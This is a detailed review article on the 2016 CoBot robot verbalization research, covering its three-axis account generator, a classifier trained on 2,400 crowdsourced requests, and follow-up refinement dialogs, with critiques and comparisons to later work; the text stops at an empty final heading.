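# Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization (Perera, Selvaraj, Rosenthal and Veloso, 2016)

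## How the robot turns a route into an account

Verbalization means converting a robot's record of what it did into ordinary language. The name follows visualization, which turns data into pictures. Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic generation and refinement of robot verbalization*, applied the idea to a mobile robot in an office building. A person could ask the robot how it had got there, then ask for the account again with more, less or different detail. A program writes an account of the route at a chosen level of detail, and a classifier trained on people's requests picks the level from the person's sentence. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) had presented the program a month earlier in *Verbalization*, and the second paper reuses it almost unchanged.

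### CoBot and its log files

The robot is CoBot, short for Collaborative Robot, a wheeled service robot at Carnegie Mellon University, which had four of them by 2015. A CoBot can go to a room, deliver a message, carry an object between offices in its basket or escort a visitor. People order these tasks through a website, by speech or on the robot's touch screen. The robot has no hands, so it has to ask someone nearby to press the elevator button. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, Rossi and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides with the group's papers attached, reports that the robots had driven more than 1,200 kilometers on their own.

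One of the attached papers reports that the group ran a single CoBot on the upper four floors of its building for two weeks, two hours each weekday. The robot completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes, about four minutes each, and 66 of them involved an elevator ride. The robot was out of sight for much of that time. Marquart (2016), in *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions*, reported that the researchers themselves began to wonder what happened on these trips.

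In practice, only the robot's log files showed where it had been. *Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) says that such a file holds every message the robot's software modules exchange, on more than 50 topics at 60 hertz. The messages cover the robot's position, battery voltage, sensor readings and current task, and the buttons people press on its screen. Developers read these files to find bugs, but the files are of no use to someone in an office who wants to know where the robot has been with the mail.

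Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso considered three kinds of people who might want an account of the robot's route. A researcher debugging the robot wants to hear about every stretch of the route. An office worker may only want to know why the robot was late. Someone walking with it may want its speed and the distance covered. Veloso drew a similar contrast for Marquart, between a developer who expects a long account that includes battery levels and a visitor who wants to know how long it takes to get from one office to another. A fixed account would not suit most of these people. Programs that described movement already existed, including robot soccer commentators and systems that give walking directions, but Rosenthal and colleagues found none that varied the length or depth of its descriptions.

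### The authors and the grant

Perera and Veloso worked in Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, Selvaraj in its Robotics Institute, and Rosenthal at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center that the university operates. Rosenthal's doctoral work was on robots that get people to do what the robots cannot. In Rosenthal and Veloso's *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, a robot that finds nobody at the elevator goes to an occupied office to bring someone back. This finished tasks four minutes sooner, on average, than waiting at the elevator.

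Perera had worked in the opposite direction, from human language to robot action. In *Handling Complex Commands as Service Robot Task Requests*, Perera and Veloso extracted the structure of commands with conditions and alternatives. They added dialog with the user because extraction became less reliable as commands became more complex. The division of labor in 2016 followed these interests, with Rosenthal as first author of the paper on producing accounts and Perera as first author of the paper on requesting them.

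An AI safety grant paid for part of the work. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, selected 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Veloso's project was one of the 37. The institute's grant page, *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*, lists the amount as $200,000. Veloso argues there that systems that sense, decide and act among people need to make their internal state visible, including their interpretations and choices, so that people can ask a robot about an action and correct it where necessary. In her view, a robot has to be able to explain itself before it can be safe and before people will accept and trust it. The National Science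 Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Department of Defense also paid for parts of the work.

For that argument to hold, the account has to be accurate, people have to understand it, and their understanding has to lead to useful corrections. The verbalization papers work on the first step, which is getting the robot to produce a readable account at all.

### The map and the three axes

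The program depends on CoBot's map, which Rosenthal and colleagues write as M = ⟨P, E⟩. P is a set of points, where each point p = (x, y, b, z) is a position (x, y) on floor z of building b. E is a set of edges, where each edge e = ⟨p₁, p₂, d, t⟩ joins two points and includes the distance d between them and the time t the robot needs to travel between them. The map covers three buildings connected by bridges. Each floor has its own coordinate system, and the elevators and bridges link the floors.

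Points on the map can also have a room number and a room type, such as office, kitchen, bathroom or stairs, and separate lists record which points belong to each corridor or bridge. Given a start S and a finish F, the route planner returns an ordered list of waypoints and the straight edges that connect them, so the robot turns only at waypoints.

The simplest way to describe such a route is to list its edges and turns in order. For one short route, this gives 8.5 meters straight, a left turn, 24.9 meters straight, another left turn, and 3.62 meters to the destination. This is accurate, but a roboticist might prefer the exact coordinates of the turns, and someone who works in the building would find room numbers more useful. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore defined a three-axis verbalization space, the set of possible accounts of one route.

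Abstraction sets the vocabulary of the account. Level 1 uses the robot's own coordinates. Level 2 converts these into angles, distances and times, Level 3 into left and right turns and straight stretches, and Level 4 into the names of rooms, corridors and bridges.

Locality is the part of the route that the account covers. Global Environment covers the whole route, Region covers one building or one floor, and Location covers a single place, such as the eighth-floor kitchen, and everything on the route within a fixed distance of it.

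Specificity is how much detail the account contains. A General Picture gives only the start and end of the route or its totals, a Summary gives the same information for each floor of each building, and a Detailed Narrative describes every edge of the route.

Four levels of abstraction, three of locality and three of specificity make 36 combinations. Selvaraj (2017), in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, a master's thesis that restates the method, sets out what goes into an account of a whole route:

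| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Picture | start and finish coordinates | total distance and time | total distance and time | first and last landmark |
| Summary | start and finish coordinates on each floor | distance and time on each floor | distance and angles on each floor | first and last landmark on each floor |
| Detailed Narrative | start and finish coordinates, time for each edge | angle at each turn, distance and time for each edge | left or right at each turn, distance for each edge | every landmark on the route |

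The authors describe the axes as orthogonal, meaning that a user can change one without changing the others. The table shows that this is not entirely true. A General Picture contains the same facts at Level 2 as at Level 3, so the 36 combinations yield at most 33 accounts with different content. The choice of axes is based on earlier research into what people want from directions and from explanations by software. For instance, Dan Bohus and colleagues found in 2014 that directions work better when they mix landmarks with concrete details and are more specific at some places than at others. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that others could add more axes.

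### From office 3201 to office 7416

The Variable Verbalization algorithm takes a route, a map and a point (a, l, s) in the verbalization space, and returns an account in English. Rosenthal and colleagues apply it to a route in the university's Gates building. The robot leaves office 3201 on the third floor, drives down the 3200 corridor and turns right to the elevator. On the seventh floor it crosses a bridge, turns left at the kitchen, follows the 7400 corridor and takes the first right to office 7416. A researcher wants a full account of the route, which corresponds to Level 4, Global Environment, Detailed Narrative.

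1. The program reads the three settings.
2. It selects a vocabulary to match the abstraction setting. For Level 4 this is the large list of rooms, corridors and bridges. The lists for the other levels are much smaller and contain terms such as "meters" and "left turns".
3. It labels the points of the route from the map. The first point becomes Office-3201, the points after it Corridor-3200, and so on up to Office-7416.
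4. It cuts the route down to the part that the locality setting covers. Here the setting is Global Environment, and the whole route stays.
5. It divides the route into segments, one for each statement in the account. Neighboring points with the same label merge, which leaves seven segments: the first office, the first corridor, the elevator, the bridge, the kitchen, the second corridor and the last office.
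6. It fills a sentence template for each segment. The authors wrote five templates by hand for Level 4: one each for the start, the finish, a room on the way, an elevator ride, and a corridor or bridge. Some templates offer two verbs, such as "visited" and "passed", and the program picks one at random to avoid repetition.
7. It joins the statements with the word "then".

The 47-word account opens with "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues in the same way through all seven segments. It leaves out every turn. At Level 4, place names replace the geometry, so only a reader who knows the building could retrace the route.

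Someone who accompanied the robot might only want to know how far they traveled together on the seventh floor. The settings are then Level 2, the seventh floor of Gates as the Region, and General Picture. In step 3, the program attaches distances to the edges instead of names. Step 4 discards the third floor, so the route begins at its first point on the seventh. Step 5 merges the rest into one segment and adds up the distance and time. One template is enough, so step 7 has nothing to join. The result is "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." This works out to about 0.75 meters per second. The only fact this account shares with the other account of the route is the seventh floor.

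Such templates were an ordinary technique in 2016, but later systems have largely left the wording to language models. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) describe a design that stores the robot's logs in a searchable database, where a language model finds the relevant entries and summarizes them. They warn that such a system, though it can take questions nobody foresaw, can also make up an answer when the logs do not contain one. The 2016 program cannot make up facts because it takes them all from the map or the route, so its accounts are wrong only where one of those is wrong.

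Someone has to name the rooms and corridors before the program can mention them, and Selvaraj concluded that repeating this for every new environment was impractical. In part of the thesis, Selvaraj works toward automating the task with a neural network that recognizes from a camera image which floor the robot has reached by elevator.

### The check on 24 routes

To see whether the settings changed the output, Rosenthal and colleagues generated 24 random routes in the Gates building, 12 on a single floor and 12 across several. They ran the program on each route with all 36 combinations of settings, which produced 864 accounts, and counted the words and numbers in them.

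Detailed Narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the level of abstraction. Summaries averaged 14 to 21 words and General Pictures 10 to 18. The last two ranges overlap because the program writes one Summary phrase for each floor, so the Summary of a single-floor route is the same as its General Picture. Half of the routes were on a single floor. For a robot that stays on one floor, the specificity axis has in effect two settings instead of three.

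Abstraction had a smaller effect on length. Short accounts were longer at Level 4 than at Levels 2 and 3 because place names take more words than a distance and a time. Short accounts at Level 4 also contained hardly any numbers, although Detailed Narratives at that level included office numbers. Narrowing the locality shortened all the accounts.

The paper concludes that the method succeeded in varying the accounts, and the word counts support this. Word counts are a weak test, though, of a method meant to suit different people. They can show that a Detailed Narrative is longer than a Summary, but not whether the office worker or the visitor would find either one useful. Only readers could judge that, and the paper reports no test with readers.

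### Plans, trips and reasons

The program receives a route plan, which can describe a trip the robot is about to make or one it has finished. Rosenthal and colleagues state that they do not distinguish the two. They present this as a sign of generality, because the same account in the future tense would serve as driving directions. Level 2 accepts either expected or actual times, so the "75 seconds" in the short account could be an estimate or a measurement.

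The difference matters when a CoBot departs from its plan, as it may when it detects a blocked hallway and the scheduling software looks for another route. An account generated from the original plan would then describe, in the past tense, a corridor the robot never entered. Selvaraj writes that the algorithm can also work from log files and live data, which would remove the problem, but both worked examples and the 24-route check used plans. Two years later, Perera and Veloso built a system that answered questions from the logs of past trips. When asked for its shortest task, the robot gave a date in April 2013, a duration of 42 seconds, and three offices with the clock time at each, so that the user could check the answer.

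The other limit is that the program cannot give reasons. The slides for Veloso's 2017 talk list questions people might ask a robot, including "Which path did you take?", "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?" The program answers the first well. For the second, it can restrict its account to the area around the elevator, but it describes only that stretch of the route and doesn't mention a wait or a crowd. It cannot answer the third at all, even though a late robot is one of the opening examples in the paper by Rosenthal and colleagues.

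Selvaraj's thesis distinguishes a description, which states what the robot did, from an explanation, which also gives the reason. "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and adding that this was the shortest path makes it an explanation. In another of Selvaraj's examples, a passenger asks an autonomous car why it is taking the longer route, and the car should be able to answer that there is heavy traffic on the shorter one. That answer requires information about the rejected route and the reason for rejecting it. The Variable Verbalization algorithm has neither, since it receives only the chosen route. Selvaraj later generated a different kind of explanation, which named the objects in a camera image that had led the robot to conclude which floor it was on.

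The missing facts were already available, at least for lateness. CoBot's logs record whether something is blocking its path, and in analyzing the two-week deployment, the group had already split the time for each task into waiting for help, riding the elevator, driving, and standing in front of an obstacle. A robot that compared those figures with the expected time on each edge could have reported, for example, that it lost three minutes at the elevator. But the 2016 program has no label or template for waiting. Veloso told Marquart that "in the future" people may want to ask robots why they made their choices.

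How much the gap matters depends on what people ask. Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 participants videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions for the robots. Questions about the details of what the robot had done were the largest category, at 22.5 percent, and people new to robotics asked them more than experienced people did. Why-questions received the second-lowest average rating for importance. These results suggest that a robot that can describe its work well is useful even if it can do nothing else. However, the videos came from public demonstrations, and a person watching a robot fold a shirt has less reason to ask why than someone whose delivery is late. The participants also gave their highest ratings to questions that an account of a route doesn't answer, about how a robot would handle a difficult situation and how it makes sure that it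 acts correctly.

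## How the robot learned to read requests

The Variable Verbalization algorithm needs a setting on each of its three axes, but people in an office are unlikely to ask a robot for "Level 4, Global Environment, Detailed Narrative". Perera and colleagues use a more likely request, "Please, tell me exactly your experience for your whole path to get here", to show what the robot has to infer. "Whole path" indicates the entire route, and "exactly" indicates a Detailed Narrative. The request doesn't specify a level of abstraction, so the robot uses its default, a high level.

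One way to do this is to hand-write rules that tie certain words to certain settings. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn that such rules can be fragile when situations or data change, and that people are not always good at thinking them up. Perera and colleagues instead collected requests from 100 people and used them to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples which class a new sentence belongs to.

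### The survey

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of them read a short description of the robot and then had to imagine that it had just arrived at their office and that they wanted to know how it had got there. Twelve pages followed, all with the same three parts:

1. A prompt asked how the participant would request a certain kind of account, such as a thorough one. The participant typed a sentence.
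2. The page showed an example of an account the robot could give.
3. A new prompt asked for the opposite, in this case a briefer version, and the participant typed another sentence.

Six pages covered the two ends of each axis, and the other six repeated the same questions. With 100 participants, 12 pages and two sentences a page, the survey produced 2,400 sentences. Every opening prompt began with "How would you ask the robot", and the rest depended on the page:

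| Axis | End | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | High | "for an easy to read recount of its path?" |
| Abstraction | Low | "for a recount of its path in terms of what the robot computes?" |
| Specificity | High | "to thoroughly recount its path?" |
| Specificity | Low | "to briefly recount its path?" |
| Locality | High | "to focus its recounting of the path near the elevator?" |
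| Locality | Low | "to recount each part of its entire path?" |

High locality, somewhat confusingly, means a narrow account of one place, and low locality means the whole route.

The replies varied widely. One participant typed "How did you get here?" Another wanted "a summary of statistics regarding the time that you took in each segment", and a third asked about the path just before, during and after the elevator ride. Some make sense only as a reply to an account the person has just read, such as "Can you please eliminate the time and office numbers?"

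### Six labels

Training a classifier usually requires someone to label every example by hand. Perera and colleagues could have a program attach the labels because they already knew which prompt each sentence answered. A sentence typed under the "thoroughly" prompt was labeled high specificity, and the sentence typed below it, under the request for a briefer version, was labeled low specificity. The only manual work was correcting typos such as "pleaes".

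The design also made the six labels equally common. Each end of an axis was the opening request on two pages and the opposite request on two others, so each participant wrote four sentences for every label, which gave 400 sentences per label in total. A program that guessed at random would be right about 17 percent of the time. This balance makes accuracy a fair measure here, whereas it can mislead when one label is far more common than the others. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a million tweets, of which 100 are about a certain company's pies. A program that marks every tweet as "not about pie" is 99.99 percent accurate but finds none of the tweets it was meant to find.

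The labels cover only the ends of the axes, so Level 2, Level 3, Region and Summary have no label. The participant who asked for the time spent in each segment wanted something close to a Level 2 account, which the classifier cannot choose.

### From words to a label

The classifier uses features, which are properties of a sentence that a program can count. The simplest is the unigram, a single word. A program that uses only unigrams treats a sentence as a "bag of words", counting how often each word occurs and ignoring the order. Lemmatized unigrams are words in their dictionary form, so "took" and "takes" both count as "take". A bigram is a pair of neighboring words, such as "more detail", and preserves a little of the word order.

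Naive Bayes, one of the two methods that Perera and colleagues tried, was already more than fifty years old. It gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest:

score(label) = P(label) × P(word₁ | label) × P(word₂ | label) × …

P(label) is the share of training sentences with that label, here one sixth. P(word | label) is that word's share of all the words in those sentences. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent once the label is fixed, which isn't true of English. For example, "near" and "elevator" often appear together in requests about the elevator.

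A word that never occurred under a label would have a probability of zero and wipe out the whole product. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual remedy, which is to add one to every count:

P(word | label) = (count of the word under the label + 1) / (all words under the label + size of the vocabulary)

Suppose that someone types "Summarize the elevator ride". All the numbers in this example are invented. Each label's sentences contain 4,000 words in total, and the corpus has a vocabulary of 1,000 different words, so the denominator is always 5,000. For two of the six labels, the counts might be:

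| Word | Count under low specificity | Probability | Count under high locality | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summarize | 99 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.001 |
| the | 199 | 0.04 | 299 | 0.06 |
| elevator | 0 | 0.0002 | 249 | 0.05 |
| ride | 0 | 0.0002 | 9 | 0.002 |

Multiplying down the columns gives 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ for low specificity and 6 × 10⁻⁹ for high locality. P(label) is one sixth for both, so it does not affect the comparison. High locality scores nearly 190 times higher. If the other four labels score lower still, the robot will restrict its account to the elevator.

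The classifier returns one label per sentence, so it misses the request for a summary, which is half of what the person wanted. It would also miss part of the sentence with "exactly" and "whole path", which Perera and colleagues interpret as setting two axes at once.

The other method was logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight for each label and adjusts all the weights together to separate the labels as well as possible. If two words nearly always occur together, it can divide the weight between them, whereas Naive Bayes counts them as two separate pieces of evidence. The paper lists "Linear Regression" among its methods but credits the best result to "Logistic Regression". "Linear" is probably a mistake, because linear regression predicts a quantity, while logistic regression predicts the probability of a class, which suits this task better.

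### The accuracy figures

Logistic regression did best, labeling 73.37 percent of sentences correctly. Naive Bayes reached 72.11 percent with unigrams, 71.35 percent with lemmatized unigrams and 69 percent with bigrams. All four figures are more than four times the rate for guessing, so the words in the requests do help predict the labels.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. Logistic regression beat Naive Bayes with unigrams by 1.26 percentage points, or about 30 sentences in 2,400. Jurafsky and Martin note that one classifier can beat another by chance on a particular set of examples, and recommend resampling the examples many times to see how often the lead remains. Perera and colleagues report no such test, and describe the two methods as performing similarly.

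Bigrams did worse even though they carry more information, which Perera and colleagues attribute to the small size of the corpus. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million pairs, most of which never occur in 2,400 short sentences. "Briefly" might appear a hundred times in the training data, but "briefly describe" only twice and "briefly outline" not at all. The training data then provides little or no evidence about most of the pairs in a new sentence.

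Perera and colleagues also trained the classifiers on smaller, randomly chosen groups of participants, and every method improved as the group grew. They conclude that the vocabulary, though diverse, had converged on a manageable set of keywords with 100 people. But each new participant also added 24 sentences, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from having more people and how much from having more text.

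Perera et al. expect a robot in daily use to keep improving as it gathers more requests. But the labels on the survey sentences came from the prompts that accompanied them. Requests made in daily use have no such prompts, so someone would have to label them, or the robot would have to infer each label from how the person who asked reacts to its account.

Other researchers soon replaced word counts with neural networks. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (2017) used deep networks to interpret commands to a robot at several levels of abstraction. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a system that narrates a robot's work in three fixed modes instead of a space of settings. "Alert" covers only what needs the user's attention, "info" gives a short summary without numbers, and "debug" includes everything.

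### Words borrowed from the prompts

Perera and colleagues conclude that the survey, which never mentioned verbalization or the three axes, did not prime people to phrase their requests in particular ways, but the wording of the prompts makes this doubtful. The prompts include words that identify a label, such as "briefly", "thoroughly", "easy to read", "entire path" and "near the elevator", and a participant in a hurry could copy them. In the paper's demonstration, the user asks the robot to rephrase "in terms of what you computed", which is nearly the wording of the low-abstraction prompt.

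In *Crowdsourcing the Acquisition of Natural Language Corpora* (2012), Wang, Bohus and colleagues measured how much people borrow a prompt's wording. They gave online workers a request, such as finding a Chinese restaurant in Seattle, as a sentence, a short scenario or a list, and asked them to put it in their own words. They checked whether prompts with the same meaning but different wording led to different replies. The correlation was 0.43 for sentences, 0.23 for scenarios and 0.08 for lists. Perera and colleagues used sentences, the format whose wording influenced people most. Wang and colleagues caution that these results need confirmation, partly because they did not write the three kinds of prompt in the same way.

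Copying can make a classifier look better than it is. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets that online workers had written after reading instructions with examples. On average, 73 percent of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, and about 61 percent of the workers' own sentences repeated it. In seven of the datasets, the smaller language models averaged 56.4 out of 100 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on questions without it. The comparison with the robot survey is loose because its participants saw no sample requests, and Parmar and colleagues found much less repetition when they removed the examples. Still, copied words probably raised the robot classifier's score modestly.

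The paper does not report comparing the classifier with a simple set of rules, one for each cue word in the prompts. If those rules labeled close to 73 percent of the 2,400 sentences correctly, the classifier would have learned little beyond the prompts. The word "elevator" is a particular worry because the high-locality prompt names no other place. In the demonstration, the classifier correctly labels a request about an open area, but that is only one sentence.

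Narrow training language is still a problem for robots. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into movement, and *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) describes the language in their training data as much narrower and more repetitive than ordinary human language.

### What a label records

Each label records what the prompt asked for, which may not be what the participant wrote. "How did you get here?" has a label, but its wording doesn't fit one axis better than another. "Can you please eliminate the time and office numbers?" could be a request for less detail or for a different vocabulary. In the later user study, a participant who was supposed to ask for a shorter description said "Tell me about your whole path." The survey's method would have labeled that sentence as low specificity, although it reads as a request for the entire route.

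Mislabeled sentences make the classifier look worse than it is, because sensible readings are counted as errors. They also add noise to its training. The simplest way to find out how many errors are of this kind would be to have people label a sample of the sentences without seeing the prompts. If they agreed with the survey's labels only about three quarters of the time, the classifier's 73 percent would be close to the best possible score.

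The paper also does not report which labels the classifier confused with each other, though some errors are worse than others. Someone who wants an easy account may not mind getting a brief one, but a person who wants the whole route has to ask again if the robot only mentions the elevator.

### Would it work for new people?

The accuracy figures come from cross-validation, in which researchers train a classifier on part of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat with different parts held out. Perera and colleagues describe "10 leave-one-out cross validation tests". Leave-one-out normally means that each test uses a single example, but ten tests of one sentence each could only give an accuracy that is a multiple of 10 percent. The researchers may have held out ten blocks of sentences, or all the sentences from certain participants, but the paper does not say which.

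The difference matters because every participant answered each question twice, six pages apart, and many probably typed nearly the same sentence both times. If the split ignored who wrote what, one version could be in the training data and the other in the test data, which would inflate the classifier's score.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested how large this kind of effect can be. On science questions by 84 writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions from groups of writers absent from the training data than on a random selection. In two other datasets, accuracy fell in only about half of the tests. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test examples. *Cascading Biases* (2022) found almost no effect in another dataset, where accuracy was 87.4 percent when the data was split by writer and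 87.1 percent when it was not.

Geva and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst when a few people write most of the examples. One writer wrote 24 percent of the science questions, whereas each participant in the robot survey wrote 1 percent of the sentences, which suggests a smaller drop in accuracy, though the repeated questions suggest a larger one. Perera and colleagues also tried several combinations of features and methods and reported the most successful, which tends to raise the best score a little unless the final test uses a separate set of sentences. So 73 percent is probably somewhat too high for people whose sentences were not in the training data. In the later study, which had seven new users and a slightly different task, the classifier labeled 54.76 percent of requests correctly.

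## How a follow-up request changes the account

Someone who has just heard how the robot reached their office may want a shorter version, or only the part near the elevator. Earlier research on follow-up requests mostly dealt with listeners who had not understood, but Perera and colleagues wanted people to be able to ask for a different account because they preferred one. In a refinement, the person asks for one change and the robot keeps its other settings. This requires nothing beyond the classifier and the Variable Verbalization algorithm, as long as the robot remembers its current point in the verbalization space.

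### One setting at a time

The current point (a, l, s) holds the settings behind the last account. When the person speaks again, the classifier assigns one label to the sentence, and that label replaces one setting:

| Label | New setting |
|---|---|
| High abstraction | a = Level 4 |
| Low abstraction | a = Level 1 |
| High locality | l = one Location |
| Low locality | l = Global Environment |
| High specificity | s = Detailed Narrative |
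| Low specificity | s = General Picture |

The algorithm then runs again on the same route. If a person who has heard a detailed account of the whole route says "OK robot, now tell me only what happened near the elevator," the point moves from (Level 4, Global Environment, Detailed Narrative) to (Level 4, elevator, Detailed Narrative). An opening request works the same way, except that defaults have to fill the two settings it doesn't specify.

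### The demonstration

Perera and colleagues demonstrate the method on a route from office 7717 to office 7501, with three requests in a row:

| What the user asks for | Label | Point after the update |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly how you got here" | High specificity | (Level 4, Global Environment, Detailed Narrative) |
| only the open area | High locality | (Level 4, open area, Detailed Narrative) |
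| the same "in terms of what you computed" | Low abstraction | (Level 1, open area, Detailed Narrative) |

The exact account covers the whole route, past office 7416, through corridor 7400 and past open area 730, with a time for each and a total of 98 seconds. The account of the open area has two short sentences, which place the robot near open area 730 and give its starting point, office 7407, and its path through corridor 7400. After the last request, the account replaces these names with map coordinates for two straight stretches, from (−1.36, 31.22) to (10.79, 30.20) and on to (16.0, 30.63).

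The classifier, a Naive Bayes version that counts single words, gets all three labels right. It labeled 72 percent of the survey sentences correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get three requests in a row right about 37 percent of the time, so the demonstration shows a better result than the method would usually give.

The accounts have flaws. The one about the open area has the words "on floor" with no number after them, apparently because the program left a slot in the template empty. It describes what was nearby but not what the robot did there. It also omits the times, even though the user had asked for a smaller area and specificity was still set to Detailed Narrative.

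### Asking again after a mistake

Perera and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with this classifier will sometimes give the wrong kind of account. They argue that this "should not be considered a problem", because the user can refine the request through the same dialog. If each attempt had an independent 73 percent chance of success, the robot would succeed within two attempts 93 percent of the time and within three attempts 98 percent of the time.

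But the attempts are not independent, because a trained classifier gives the same sentence the same label every time. Repeating a request word for word therefore doesn't help, and with the Naive Bayes version, neither does reordering the words. The person has to find new words without knowing which of the old ones caused the error.

Some mistakes also take an extra request to fix. For example, when a user has heard the exact account and wants only the open area, five of the six labels are wrong. Three of them match the robot's current settings, so the robot would repeat itself. The other two, low abstraction and low specificity, would change a setting the user was happy with. If the robot chose low specificity, it would give only a General Picture of the whole route. A successful second request would then produce a General Picture of the open area, and the user would need a third request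 to get the detail back. At the survey's accuracy, the second and third requests would both succeed about 54 percent of the time.

Perera and colleagues describe no command for undoing a change and no step in which the robot checks what the user meant. Either would have been easy to add. Naive Bayes scores every label, so the robot could have asked a question whenever the two best scores were close. Perera and colleagues are right that mistakes do little harm, since a bad account wastes a few seconds of the listener's time. Only a test of whole dialogs could show whether people can recover from mistakes, and the seven-person study scored each request once.

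Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026), in *From Woofs to Words*, ran a test of this kind on a robotic guide dog. The robot uses a large language model to match a request such as "I'm thirsty" to a list of known destinations. A separate planner works out how long each trip would take and how many doors are on the way, and the language model describes these options to the handler, who can then choose. The robot asks a question if the request is unclear, and asks the handler to reword the request if they turn down every option.

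The researchers collected 77 pairs of a destination and a reason for going there, and had GPT-4 play a blind person who avoids naming the destination. A dialog counted as a success only if it ended with the right place within six turns, and the system succeeded in 94.8 percent of dialogs. When the researchers randomly altered characters in the user's replies, each with a 30 percent probability, accuracy fell by only 5.2 percent, while a system that looked for keywords failed.

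This supports the idea that dialog can make up for misunderstandings, at least when the robot also asks questions and doesn't depend on exact words. But the task is different, because a destination is easier to confirm than a level of detail, and a language model is probably a more patient user than a person. Hayamizu and colleagues also recruited seven legally blind people to walk with the robot while an operator controlled its movements. The participants rated ease of communication at 4.50 out of 5 when the robot described both its plans and the surroundings, and at 4.33 when it barely spoke. That difference is about what one participant answering a point higher would produce.

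### Requests that six labels cannot capture

Each request gets a single label, which changes a single setting, so the robot can't fully follow a request that requires two changes. One such request asks for "exactly" what happened on the "whole path". At the start of a conversation, the robot may still give the right account if the classifier picks high specificity and the default locality happens to be the whole route. After an account of the elevator alone, the robot would need to change both settings but can change only one. For the demonstration, Perera and colleagues used a shorter version of the sentence that leaves out the "whole path".

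One remedy would be a separate classifier for each axis, with "no change" as a possible answer. The survey data would not train these classifiers well, because each sentence is labeled for only one axis. A sentence collected under the "thoroughly" prompt might also ask for the whole route, but it would have no label for that.

The labels also name only the ends of the axes. Perera and colleagues do not say how far a label moves a setting, but in the demonstration abstraction goes from Level 4 to Level 1 in one step. If every update works like this, then once a person has changed all three settings, further requests can reach only 8 of the 36 combinations. Someone who finds a Detailed Narrative slightly too long and asks for a briefer one would get a General Picture. If that is too short, asking for more would bring back the Detailed Narrative. They could not get the Summary in between, which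 may be what they wanted.

Moving one level at a time would solve this for "briefer" but not for "brief", which means a short account whatever came before. The survey gave both kinds of request the same labels, so the classifier cannot distinguish them.

Some evidence suggests that people want the middle levels. *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (Boggess, Chen and Feng, 2020) adapted the three axes to a robot on a grid map and added a fourth setting for the robot's goal, such as the shortest or the safest route. Its 88 online participants chose the settings from drop-down lists. For vocabulary, 77 chose left and right turns and 11 chose landmarks. Left and right turns roughly match CoBot's unlabeled Level 3, and landmarks are its default. The comparison is imperfect because the participants had never been to the places on the map, whereas people who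 work in a building know its rooms and corridors.

Drop-down lists avoid misreading altogether, and 53 of the 88 participants used them to change their settings at least once, making 178 changes in total. The system of Boggess and colleagues also has the checking step that CoBot lacked. If only the style of the account has changed, it asks whether the user just wants a different explanation of the same plan. If the goal has changed, it asks for confirmation before planning a new route. After trying this on three examples, 93 percent of participants said they liked it.

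Participants were more satisfied with accounts that followed their settings than with a basic account, but did not report understanding them better. The gain in satisfaction is hard to interpret because, in the study's example, the personalized account gives a reason for the move ("because it leads to the shortest route") and the basic one doesn't. People may have liked the reason more than the choice of settings.

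### Which place does the user mean?

High locality limits the robot's description to one place without specifying which one. Perera and colleagues do not explain how the robot matches "the open area" to open area 730. On this route, a simple search of the map's labels would have been enough, since the account mentions only one open area. On the route from office 3201 to office 7416, "the corridor" could mean either of two corridors. The classifier's labels contain no place names, so they can't be used to identify the right one.

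In 2017, Perera and Veloso worked with researchers in Karlsruhe on a similar program for the kitchen robot ARMAR-III. *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, by Zhu, Perera and colleagues, describes the design. The program takes the time and the object of interest from the user's query as separate inputs, which replace locality, and uses them to select entries from the robot's log. A new axis, called semantic, determines whether the robot describes the whole task, its planned actions or its recorded movements. Abstraction and specificity apply only to the recorded movements, so these three axes are less independent than CoBot's.

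The levels differ greatly. At the level of planned actions, the robot reported picking up a green cup with its right hand in four seconds, while at the level of movements it reported moving its hand "a total of 44.345375 mm". But Zhu and colleagues set the levels by hand in both of their examples, ran the robot only in simulation, and left working out preferences from dialog for later.

Perera and Veloso came closer to solving the problem in 2018, with a system that answers questions about past trips. It interprets a question as an operation on the log files plus a set of filters, and they tested it on 133 sentences. A question about how many deliveries the robot made last week could become a count with one filter for the type of task and another for the dates. One sentence can therefore set several things at once, which the six labels do not allow. The system also gives checkable answers,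 which explain the computation behind a result and could make it easier to notice when the robot has misunderstood. CoBot's account of the open area helped a little with this by starting with the name of the place.

### Language models that rewrite the account

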